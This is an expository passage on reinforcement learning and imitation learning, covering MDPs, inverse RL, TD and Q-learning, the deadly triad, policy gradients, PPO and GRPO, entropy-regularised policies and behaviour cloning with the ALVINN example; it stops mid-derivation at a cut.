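# Reinforcement learning, imitation and the recovery of rewards from behaviour

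## The forward problem, the inverse problem and the place of demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A designer supplies the reward and the learning algorithm finds the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of someone's behaviour, such as a driver's or a helicopter pilot's, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best choice, or close to it. The aim is often to train a machine on that reward, which makes IRL a kind of imitation learning, the general name for methods that learn how to act from examples. Behaviour cloning, a much simpler kind, trains a model to predict what the person did in each situation, without using a reward.

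Both problems use the same mathematical description of a task, which is easiest to set up in the forward direction, where the reward is given.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The state must therefore include everything that affects the future. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough for driving around a city, but the engine, tyres and suspension also matter in racing.

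A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from some starting state produces an episode, and the return is the sum of the episode's rewards, with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of decisions in the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value, and with $\gamma = 1$ it counts in full. If the horizon is infinite, a discount below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. A task that is sure to end does not need discounting.

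The return of a single episode depends partly on luck, so the theory works with averages. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Splitting off the first reward ties the two together:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

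Substituting the left-hand formula into the right-hand one gives the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the average immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the state that comes next. (With a fixed horizon, value also depends on how many decisions remain. The notation here leaves that out.)

The forward problem is then as follows. Given the whole MDP, reward included, find a policy whose value no other policy exceeds in any state. Such a policy is optimal, and its value function $V^*$ satisfies a version of the Bellman equation with the best action in place of the average over actions:

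$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The expression in brackets is $Q^*(s,a)$. Given $Q^*$, choosing the action with the highest value in each state gives an optimal policy. This requires no further lookahead because $Q^*$ already accounts for each action's consequences.

If the transition probabilities are known and the states are few enough to list, value iteration finds $V^*$. It starts from an arbitrary guess, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the equation, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats until the numbers settle. This becomes impractical when a state has many variables, because each repetition evaluates every state. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, $n$ variables with $M$ possible settings each require $M^n$ evaluations. A robot arm with seven joint angles, at a hundred settings per joint, has $10^{14}$ states.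 In many tasks the transition probabilities are also unknown, and the learner has to find out what its actions do by trying them.

### Two routes home

A very small MDP is enough to show the machinery at work. A walker stands at a gate and wants to get home. The road takes three steps and has no mud. The field takes one step and has one unit of mud. The reward is

$$R = -w_1 \times \text{steps} - w_2 \times \text{mud}$$

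where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are how much the walker minds a step and a unit of mud. There are four states (the gate, two points along the road, and home), and the only real choice is at the gate. Every move succeeds with certainty, there is no discounting, and home ends the episode with value 0.

Let $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3.39$. The calculation runs backwards from home. The last point on the road is one step away, so its value is $-1$. The point before it has value $-1 + (-1) = -2$. At the gate, then,

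$$Q^*(\text{gate}, \text{road}) = -1 + (-2) = -3, \qquad Q^*(\text{gate}, \text{field}) = -1 - 3.39 = -4.39$$

| Route | Steps | Mud | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Field | 1 | 1 | −4.39 |

The road is optimal and $V^*(\text{gate}) = -3$. A walker who tossed a fair coin at the gate would also be following a policy, but its value there would be lower, at $-3.695$, the average of the two returns.

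### The inverse problem

Now suppose we have the map and a record of the walker setting off along the road, but we don't know the weights. The inverse problem is to recover a reward function from the map and the record.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page conference paper, posed the problem in general terms. One has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, in a variety of circumstances. One also has measurements of what its senses take in, and a model of the physical environment, the agent's own body included. The task is to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked the problem out for MDPs. The learner gets $S$, $A$, $P$ and $\gamma$ but no reward, together with the policy $\pi_E$ of an expert, and looks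 for a reward $R$ such that

$$V^{\pi_E}_R(s) \ge V^{\pi}_R(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi$$

where the subscript marks the reward that the values refer to. "Expert" is the field's word for whoever or whatever produces the behaviour. It carries no promise of skill, although the inequality above does assume that the expert acts optimally. In practice the learner seldom has the expert's whole policy, which would cover every state. It has demonstrations, meaning recorded sequences of the states the expert met and the actions it took, without rewards. Ng and Russell treated that case separately and considered it the more realistic one.

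*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes IRL as the inversion of reinforcement learning, since it infers rewards from behaviour instead of producing behaviour from rewards. The symmetry is imperfect because many different rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well, whereas the optimal policies for a forward problem, even if there are several, all share the same values.

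This makes it hard to score an inferred reward. Comparing it with the true reward number by number penalises differences that have no effect on behaviour. Counting the states where the resulting policy departs from the expert's is not much better, because a single wrong action may ruin the task. Arora and Doshi settle on the loss in value, which is how much worse the resulting policy does than the expert's when both are measured by the true reward. In the walker's case, a reward that led across the field would have an error of 1.39, even though the two policies differ at only one state. The measure requires the true reward, which is available in test problems but not in most applications.

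The same problem, or nearly the same one, goes by other names. Gammelli and colleagues use "inverse optimal control" as a synonym for IRL, while Arora and Doshi use it only for methods that recover the expert's mapping from states to actions. Economists have their own literature on inferring preferences from sequences of choices, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses alongside IRL.

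### What to do with demonstrations

One reason to use demonstrations is that rewards are hard to write down. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into heavy motorway traffic. A designer might give +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the nearest car and −1 for any action that does the opposite. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each addition must be weighed against the rest, usually by trial and error. By contrast, recordings of real drivers merging already exist. Gammelli and colleagues add that a learner may exploit a badly chosen reward in unintended ways, and that letting a robot explore freely can be expensive or dangerous.

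Given some demonstrations, the most direct thing to do is copy them. Behaviour cloning treats each recorded pair of state and action as a training example and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy to make the recorded actions likely, for instance by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning. It needs no reward, transition probabilities or contact with the environment during training, which largely explains its popularity. Its best-known weakness is that small errors can lead the learner into states the expert never visited, where it has no demonstrations to copy.

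Demonstrations can also speed up learning when the reward is already known. In chess, the result arrives only at the end of the game, and a learner that moves at random gets very little information from it. Examples of competent play give the learner a sensible starting point. The learner still optimises the known reward, so it can depart from the examples wherever it finds better moves.

IRL uses the demonstrations to infer a reward and then optimises that reward. Most methods alternate between adjusting the reward so that it accounts better for the expert's behaviour and adjusting the policy so that it does well under the new reward. Solving the inverse problem therefore includes solving a forward problem, often many times, so IRL tends to take far more computation than cloning. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is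 a weighted sum of known features, as in the walker's case, and gives an algorithm that stops after a small number of rounds. The resulting policy performs close to the expert's under the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish cloning, which learns "how" the expert solves a task, from IRL, which learns "why" the expert behaves as it does. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that plain reinforcement learning may do better than either when a good simulator makes experience easy to collect and the reward is easy to state. They also warn that imitation may work poorly when the expert is inconsistent or not very good.

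### Why anyone would want the reward

IRL takes much more computation than cloning, and the usual justification for it is that a reward may carry over to new surroundings where a policy would not. Arora and Doshi trace the argument to Russell. A policy is a list of responses fitted to one environment. Even a slight change, such as more noise in the transitions, can make those responses wrong, and the policy contains no information about how to correct them. The expert's preferences, however, may not have changed. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a city quickly and learns from an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at a junction the expert never reached. A robot that has learned a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

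The walker example also shows this in numbers. Suppose the field dries out. With the weights above, the return for crossing it rises to −1, while the return for taking the road stays at −3. A copied policy of taking the road now returns 2 less per trip than crossing the field, but a learner with the right weights would solve the forward problem again and cross. Similarly, a learner whose body differs from the expert's, such as a robot that physically can't perform a human's actions, may still be able to pursue the same ends.

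However, the argument for transfer requires a reward that is correct, at least in the respects that matter in the new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) accepts the case for transfer but stresses that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy does not determine a unique reward. One remedy is to observe the expert in several environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had shown transfer to be possible when the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics (transition probabilities). To reduce the number of demonstrations needed, the paper's method chooses which dynamics to request next based on where it is still uncertain about the reward. This reduced the number substantially in the paper's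 experiments.

A second attraction is that the learner may do better than the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation is not generally meant to outperform its source, whereas a learner that optimises an inferred reward may match or surpass the expert. But if the expert is optimal, as the standard formulation assumes, then by definition nobody can beat it on its own reward in the same environment. The learner can improve on the expert only if the expert makes mistakes, and the method must then separate what the expert was trying to do from what it did badly. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is about coming close to the expert. Still, optimising an inferred reward has produced impressive behaviour. Arora and Doshi describe an early application in which IRL estimated a skilled helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight, and reinforcement learning on the resulting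 reward then taught a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

Finally, the reward may be of interest in itself, as an explanation of the expert's behaviour. Russell had models of human and animal behaviour in mind from the start, and Ng and Russell argued that a reward often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does. The walker's reward, for example, takes two numbers, however long the road is. Researchers have used inferred rewards to predict the routes of taxi drivers and the movements of pedestrians, and a merging car could use one to predict what the driver beside it will do. For prediction in familiar conditions, any reward that reproduces the behaviour is enough. A biologist or psychologist who wants to know what an animal or a person wants needs more than that, because two rewards that predict the same behaviour can explain it differently.

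## Learning from a known reward with function approximation

Most IRL methods solve a reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward, so they face the same difficulties as reinforcement learning. Value iteration is impractical in most applications, so the learner must rely on experience and approximation.

A table of values becomes very large when there are many states. For the robot arm with seven joints, it had $10^{14}$ entries. A table also does not generalise, because correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged, so the learner knows nothing about a state until it has been there. A robot that sees through a camera almost never gets exactly the same image twice, so with a table it would have learned nothing about nearly every image it received.

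Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters $w$. The linear version is

$$V_w(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(s)$$

where the features $\phi_i(s)$ are numbers that a designer has chosen to describe the state. If one feature is the number of steps left to home, a single weight of −1 gives the right value at every point on the walker's road, however long the road is. A neural network computes its own features from raw input such as pixels. In both cases, changing a parameter to correct one state's value changes the values of other states too. This lets the learner handle states it has never met, but it can also go badly wrong.

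### Temporal-difference learning

Suppose a learner follows a fixed policy and must estimate that policy's value function without knowing the transition probabilities. It could use the Monte Carlo method, which records the return from each state at the end of every episode and averages the results. However, each return depends on many random events, so the averages converge slowly, and the learner must wait for the episode to end before it can update its estimates.

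Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates after every step. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the learner forms a target, compares it with its current estimate, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error:

$$y = r + \gamma V_w(s'), \qquad \delta = y - V_w(s), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\, \delta\, \nabla_w V_w(s)$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. The gradient $\nabla_w V_w(s)$ measures how much the estimate for $s$ changes with each parameter. In the linear case it is the feature vector $\phi(s)$.

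With a table of values and a step size of 1, information about the end of the road travels back one state per trip. If all estimates start at 0 and the walker takes the road home repeatedly, the first trip gives each of the three states the value −1, because each target is the reward of −1 plus an estimate of 0. On the second trip, the gate and the first point on the road move to −2. On the third, the gate reaches its correct value of −3.

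Building a target out of one's own estimates is called bootstrapping. The target depends on $w$, but the update treats it as a fixed number and differentiates only $V_w(s)$, so the update is called a "semi-gradient". Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that it is not the gradient of any objective function. TD learning therefore has no fixed objective that small enough steps would reduce, as they would in ordinary gradient descent. The $n$-step return is a compromise that adds up $n$ real rewards before using an estimate. A larger $n$ means less bootstrapping but more noise.

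### Q-learning

Q-learning applies the same idea to the optimal action values. The target assumes that the learner will take the best-looking action next:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_w(s',a') - Q_w(s,a), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\, \delta\, \nabla_w Q_w(s,a)$$

If $s'$ ends the episode, the target is $r$. The target does not depend on the action the learner actually takes next, so the data may come from an older policy, a deliberately random one or someone else's logs. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, whereas an on-policy method learns about the policy that produces the data. A common way to collect data is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one with a small probability $\epsilon$. With a table, Q-learning provably converges to $Q^*$ if the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the step size shrinks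 at a suitable rate.

Taking the maximum over estimated action values also biases Q-learning upward. Murphy gives the example of a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. The learner should avoid that state, since doing so is worth 0, but the largest of many noisy estimates is likely to be above zero, so the learner enters it. Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to estimate its value.

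### How the estimates can diverge

Bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation are each useful, but combining all three can make value estimates grow without limit. Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad in their textbook on reinforcement learning. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* with a two-state example that goes back to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

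In a simple version, the first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The approximation has a single parameter, $w$, and values the first state at $w$ and the second at $2w$. Setting $w = 0$ would make both values exactly right.

Take a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, and update the first state. The target is $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$, the current estimate is $w$, and the error is therefore $0.8w$. The gradient is 1, so

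$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1 \times 0.8w = 1.08w$$

Starting from $w = 1$, the parameter reaches about 2.16 after ten updates and about 2,200 after a hundred. Each update raises the estimate for the first state towards its target, but raises the target by 1.8 times as much. The same thing happens at any discount above one half, whatever the step size.

Updating the second state has the opposite effect. Its target is also $1.8w$, its estimate is $2w$ and the gradient is 2, so each update multiplies $w$ by 0.96. A learner that followed the process would pass through the first state once and then stay in the second, so $w$ would shrink to 0. But if off-policy data contain the two states equally often, each pair of updates multiplies $w$ by $1.08 \times 0.96 \approx 1.037$, and $w$ diverges.

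Without bootstrapping, the target for the first state is the observed return of 0, so each update multiplies $w$ by 0.9. In a table, the states don't share a parameter, so updating the first state no longer moves its own target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the general rule that any two members of the triad are safe together, and uses it to explain why TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned from its own games, succeeded with bootstrapping and approximation, while Baird's small 1995 counterexample diverged. The rule needs qualifying because the convergence guarantee for on-policy TD learning covers linear approximation, and Murphy warns that TD learning may diverge with nonlinear functions.

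### Deep Q-networks

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues described in 2015, has all three elements of the triad but still learned to play many Atari games from the screen image. It added two techniques to Q-learning with a neural network.

In experience replay, the learner stores its transitions in a large memory and trains on random samples from it. This uses each transition many times and breaks up the correlation between consecutive moments of play. It also makes the data more off-policy, because most of the memory comes from older versions of the policy.

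The other device is a target network, a frozen copy of the network that supplies the value of the next state. The learner only occasionally replaces the copy with the current network, so an update doesn't immediately change its own target. In the two-state example, this slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. If $\bar w$ is the frozen parameter, repeated updates of the first state make $w$ converge to $1.8\bar w$. If the learner replaces the copy every hundred updates, $w$ grows by a factor of about 1.8 in that interval, compared with about 2,200 without a target network.

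Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this matters in practice. They ran 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. The rewards and the discount meant that no true value could exceed 100, so any larger estimate was unrealistic. No run diverged without limit, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning produced unrealistic values. These often exceeded a million, though they typically came back down. Target networks and double Q-learning both made unrealistic values much rarer, and so did less bootstrapping. With plain Q-learning, the share of runs affected fell from 94% with one-step targets to 21% with ten-step targets. Larger networks gave unrealistic values more often under plain Q-learning, although the best-performing runs also used larger networks. Runs with unrealistic values tended to play badly, so the triad is a problem in practice, but it usually leads to poor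 learning rather than unbounded divergence.

Other remedies have convergence proofs. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient TD and emphatic TD as the two most important for evaluating a policy. Gradient TD replaces the semi-gradient with the gradient of a real objective. In 2018 van Hasselt and colleagues observed that practitioners had not widely adopted such methods. Murphy reports a more recent proof that even nonlinear, off-policy TD learning converges if the network is wide enough, its last-layer weights stay bounded and a normalisation step keeps its internal signals bounded.

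### Realizability, coverage and linear MDPs

Theorists state the conditions for success as assumptions about the function class and the data. The two-state example is a good test of what each assumption provides.

Realizability means that the true function lies in the class, so that for some choice of parameters $V_w$ equals $V^\pi$ in every state, or $Q_w$ equals $Q^*$ if the aim is to find an optimal policy. Approximation itself then causes no unavoidable error. Given enough examples of true values, ordinary regression would find the right function in the states those examples cover. A bootstrapping learner, however, fits targets made from its own estimates instead of true values. TD learning can diverge on the two-state problem even though the problem is realizable, with $w = 0$ exactly right.

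Coverage means that the data reach the states that matter. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data at each pair of state and action, and let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its (discounted) time that a policy $\pi$ spends there. The data cover $\pi$ with constant $C$ if $d^\pi(s,a) \le C\,\mu(s,a)$ for every pair. It follows at once that, for any non-negative measure of error $e$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e(s,a)] \le C\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e(s,a)]$$

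The estimate's average error where $\pi$ goes is then at most $C$ times its average error on the data. If $\pi$ goes somewhere with no data, no finite $C$ exists and the bound no longer applies. On-policy data cover the current policy with $C = 1$, but they may miss states that a better policy would visit, so learners need to explore.

Even together, the two assumptions are not enough for the usual algorithms. Suppose half the data come from each of the two states, so that coverage is good, and suppose the learner fits its targets exactly by least squares instead of taking small steps. Both targets are $1.8w$. The approximation has to value the second state at twice the first, and the best compromise is a new parameter of

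$$w' = \frac{1 \times 1.8w + 2 \times 1.8w}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.08w$$

The factor is again 1.08, by coincidence, and the fit gets worse every round. The function class contains the final answer but not the intermediate targets.

A linear MDP rules this out. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, define it by requiring both the rewards and the transition probabilities to be linear in a known vector of $d$ features:

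$$R(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta, \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\nu(s')$$

Here $\theta$ and $\nu$ are unknown. (The definition also lets them change from step to step.) Putting these into the Bellman equation gives, for any function $V$ at all,

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') = \phi(s,a)\cdot\Big[\theta + \gamma\sum_{s'}\nu(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

The expected target is therefore always linear in the features, so a linear approximation can represent it exactly, with $Q^*$ as a special case. If the data also cover every direction of the feature space, repeated regression amounts to value iteration plus sampling noise and converges to $Q^*$ as the noise shrinks. The data have to cover $d$ directions instead of every state, so the amount of experience needed can depend on $d$ and not on the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues also use this property for IRL.

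The two-state problem, with its single feature, is not a linear MDP. The second state has twice the feature value of the first, so its transition probabilities would have to be twice as large, but both states lead to the second with probability 1. A more flexible approximation can help. When van Hasselt and colleagues added a second adjustable parameter to the example, the estimates first grew and then returned to 0. The linear MDP is a strong assumption, and few real tasks are likely to satisfy it exactly with features known in advance.

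### Policy gradients and actor-critic methods

Q-learning needs the maximum over actions at every step, which is hard to compute when an action is, for example, a set of continuous motor torques. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$.

The obstacle is that $J$ depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the starting probability, the policy's probabilities and the transition probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of the expected return becomes an average that the learner can estimate from its own episodes:

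$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

$G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. Earlier rewards are left out because the action at step $t$ cannot affect them. The baseline $b(s)$ can be any function of the state. It does not change the average of the gradient estimate, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, but it can greatly reduce the noise.

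Suppose the walker at the gate is equally likely to take the road or the field, and let $\theta$ be the log-odds of taking the road. The gradient of the log-probability is then $+0.5$ for the road and $-0.5$ for the field, and the returns are −3 and −4.39. Without a baseline, a trip by road gives the gradient estimate $0.5 \times (-3) = -1.5$, which makes the road less likely, and a trip across the field gives $-0.5 \times (-4.39) = +2.195$. The average, $+0.3475$, is correct, but half of the individual updates move $\theta$ in the wrong direction. With the baseline set to the policy's value of −3.695, both trips give exactly $+0.3475$.

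The advantage of an action, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. An actor-critic method trains a critic $V_w$, which estimates $V^\pi$, usually by TD learning, and an actor, which is the policy. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions with positive estimated advantage. The simplest estimate of the advantage is the TD error $r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s)$. It is less noisy than an estimate based on the full return but is affected by errors in the critic, so many implementations combine TD errors over several steps.

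### PPO and GRPO

Policy gradient estimates are valid only near the policy that produced the data. Reusing one batch for many updates saves experience, but it can push the policy far from where the estimates hold. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, addressed this by limiting how much the policy gains from moving away. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action and maximises

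$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the random actions of Q-learning.) At the gate, the road has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.5. Once its probability reaches 0.6, the objective stops rewarding further increases, and the learner needs fresh data to go on. The minimum keeps the correction in place if the policy has moved in the wrong direction. Clipping removes an incentive and does not strictly forbid larger moves.

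Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version that used clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and versions that penalised the distance between the old and new policies averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, negative because of a very bad result on one task. On 49 Atari games, PPO earned the most reward over all of training in 30 games. But over the last hundred episodes, an actor-critic method with replay called ACER did best in 28 games and PPO in 19, so PPO's advantage on Atari was that it learned quickly.

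According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), PPO was long the standard algorithm for language models too. Here the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward often arrives only when the answer is complete. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) identifies two problems with using a critic in this setting. The critic is usually a second model about as large as the policy, and it must estimate a value for every token although only the last one receives a score.

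Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the critic. For each question it samples a group of $G$ answers, scores them, and uses the group's average as the baseline:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The rest of the method follows PPO, applying the clipped ratio to each token, and adds a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. GRPO computes advantages without bootstrapping and uses samples from a recent policy, so one part of the deadly triad is absent and another, off-policy training, is nearly absent. However, credit assignment is coarse, so training discourages a sound step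 in a failed answer along with the mistake.

With 64 answers per question, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. These figures compare the model with itself before reinforcement learning, so they are not evidence that GRPO beats PPO. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that if all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question, so very easy and very hard questions are wasted. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one variant of the method, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation and the adjustment for answer length.

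By 2026 GRPO was also being used to train language models that act over many steps, calling tools and running code between steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as rapidly becoming the standard for such training, where each group now consists of complete attempts at a task. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) releases GRPO baselines in several domains, along with a small model and training environments for others to build on.

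### Rewarding randomness

A small change in the reward can change the optimal policy abruptly. The walker should always take the road if the weight on mud is 2.01, but always take the field if it is 1.99. Adding a bonus for randomness makes the policy change gradually instead. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) write the objective as the expected return plus $\beta$ times the entropy of the policy in each state along the way, where entropy is $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus.

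To find the best policy, take one state and suppose that $Q(s,a)$ already includes all future rewards and bonuses. The learner chooses probabilities that add up to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[Q(s,a) - \beta \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint, shows that the expression in brackets must be the same for every action. Its average is then that same number, which is the state's value $V(s)$. Solving $Q(s,a) - \beta\log\pi(a \mid s) = V(s)$ for the policy gives

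$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This is the soft-optimal policy. Since its probabilities add up to 1, the value must be

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Together these form the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth function and approaches the ordinary equation as $\beta$ shrinks to 0. Value iteration and Q-learning still work with the same replacement.

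For the walker with the original weights, the action values at the gate are −3 and −4.39. With $\beta = 1$, the soft value is about −2.78 and the probability of taking the road is $\exp(-3 + 2.78) \approx 0.80$. With $\beta = 10$, that probability falls to about 53%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds in favour of the road are about a million to one. The choice also no longer switches suddenly. At $\beta = 1$, moving the weight on mud from 2.01 to 1.99 lowers the probability of taking the road only from 50.25% to 49.75%.

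The same derivation works if we replace the bonus with a penalty, like GRPO's, for departing from a reference policy. The soft-optimal policy then becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta)$, with $V$ again set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that for any $\beta > 0$ the soft-optimal policy is unique and the optimal values are differentiable in the reward. Both properties help when the reward has to be inferred, and maximum-entropy IRL methods model the expert as following the soft-optimal policy.

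## Behaviour cloning, compounding errors and corrections from the expert

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on demonstrations by lowering the log loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, on the expert's recorded actions. It needs no value estimates, bootstrapping or exploration. Training usually ends when the loss on held-out demonstrations stops falling. Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is the same procedure, with tokens as actions.

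Over a whole demonstration, the log loss adds up to

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = -\log \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The product is the probability that the copy, placed in each of the expert's states in turn, would choose every one of the expert's actions. A low total therefore means the copy has a good chance of matching the expert for an entire episode. This matters later because some of the theory depends on whole episodes rather than single steps.

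For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, a common choice is a normal distribution with mean $f_\theta(s)$ and fixed variance. The log loss is then the squared error $(a - f_\theta(s))^2$, up to constants, and cloning becomes ordinary regression. Regression can average two good options into a bad one. If half the recorded drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the single prediction with the lowest squared error is to drive straight at the tree. More flexible distributions avoid this.

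### ALVINN

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its main inputs were a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarser image from a laser range finder. Each of its 45 output units represented a steering curvature, and the van followed the curvature of the most active unit. The network learned to produce a peak of activation around the right curvature. At a fork in the road it could produce two peaks, one for each branch, and the steering then often swung back and forth between them.

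This first network learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than by copying a human driver. Each picture was labelled with the steering curvature that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The trained network could drive the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second, about half the speed of a conventional vision system on the same course.

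By 1991 the network was learning from a human driver, and Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that it needed only about five minutes of driving to learn a road. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings had no examples of steering back to it. Pomerleau therefore used software to make 14 extra versions of each camera image, shifted as if the van were up to 1.75 metres to the left or right, and adjusted the recorded steering to match. On long straight stretches the network also began to lose its ability to take curves, so the program kept a varied set of 200 images for training. The network then drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road that the human had not driven during training.

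Shifting the image works because simple geometry gives the steering correction that a displaced van needs. Few tasks have such a formula.

### How small errors compound

Distribution shift is the difference between the states the expert visited and the states the learner's policy leads to. How much it harms performance depends mainly on what happens after an error.

Take a task with 100 steps, each worth a reward of 1, and a copy that errs with probability 0.01 at each step. Suppose first that the copy earns nothing from its first error on, like a car that has gone off a mountain road. It collects the reward for step $t$ only if it has made no error up to and including that step, so its expected return is

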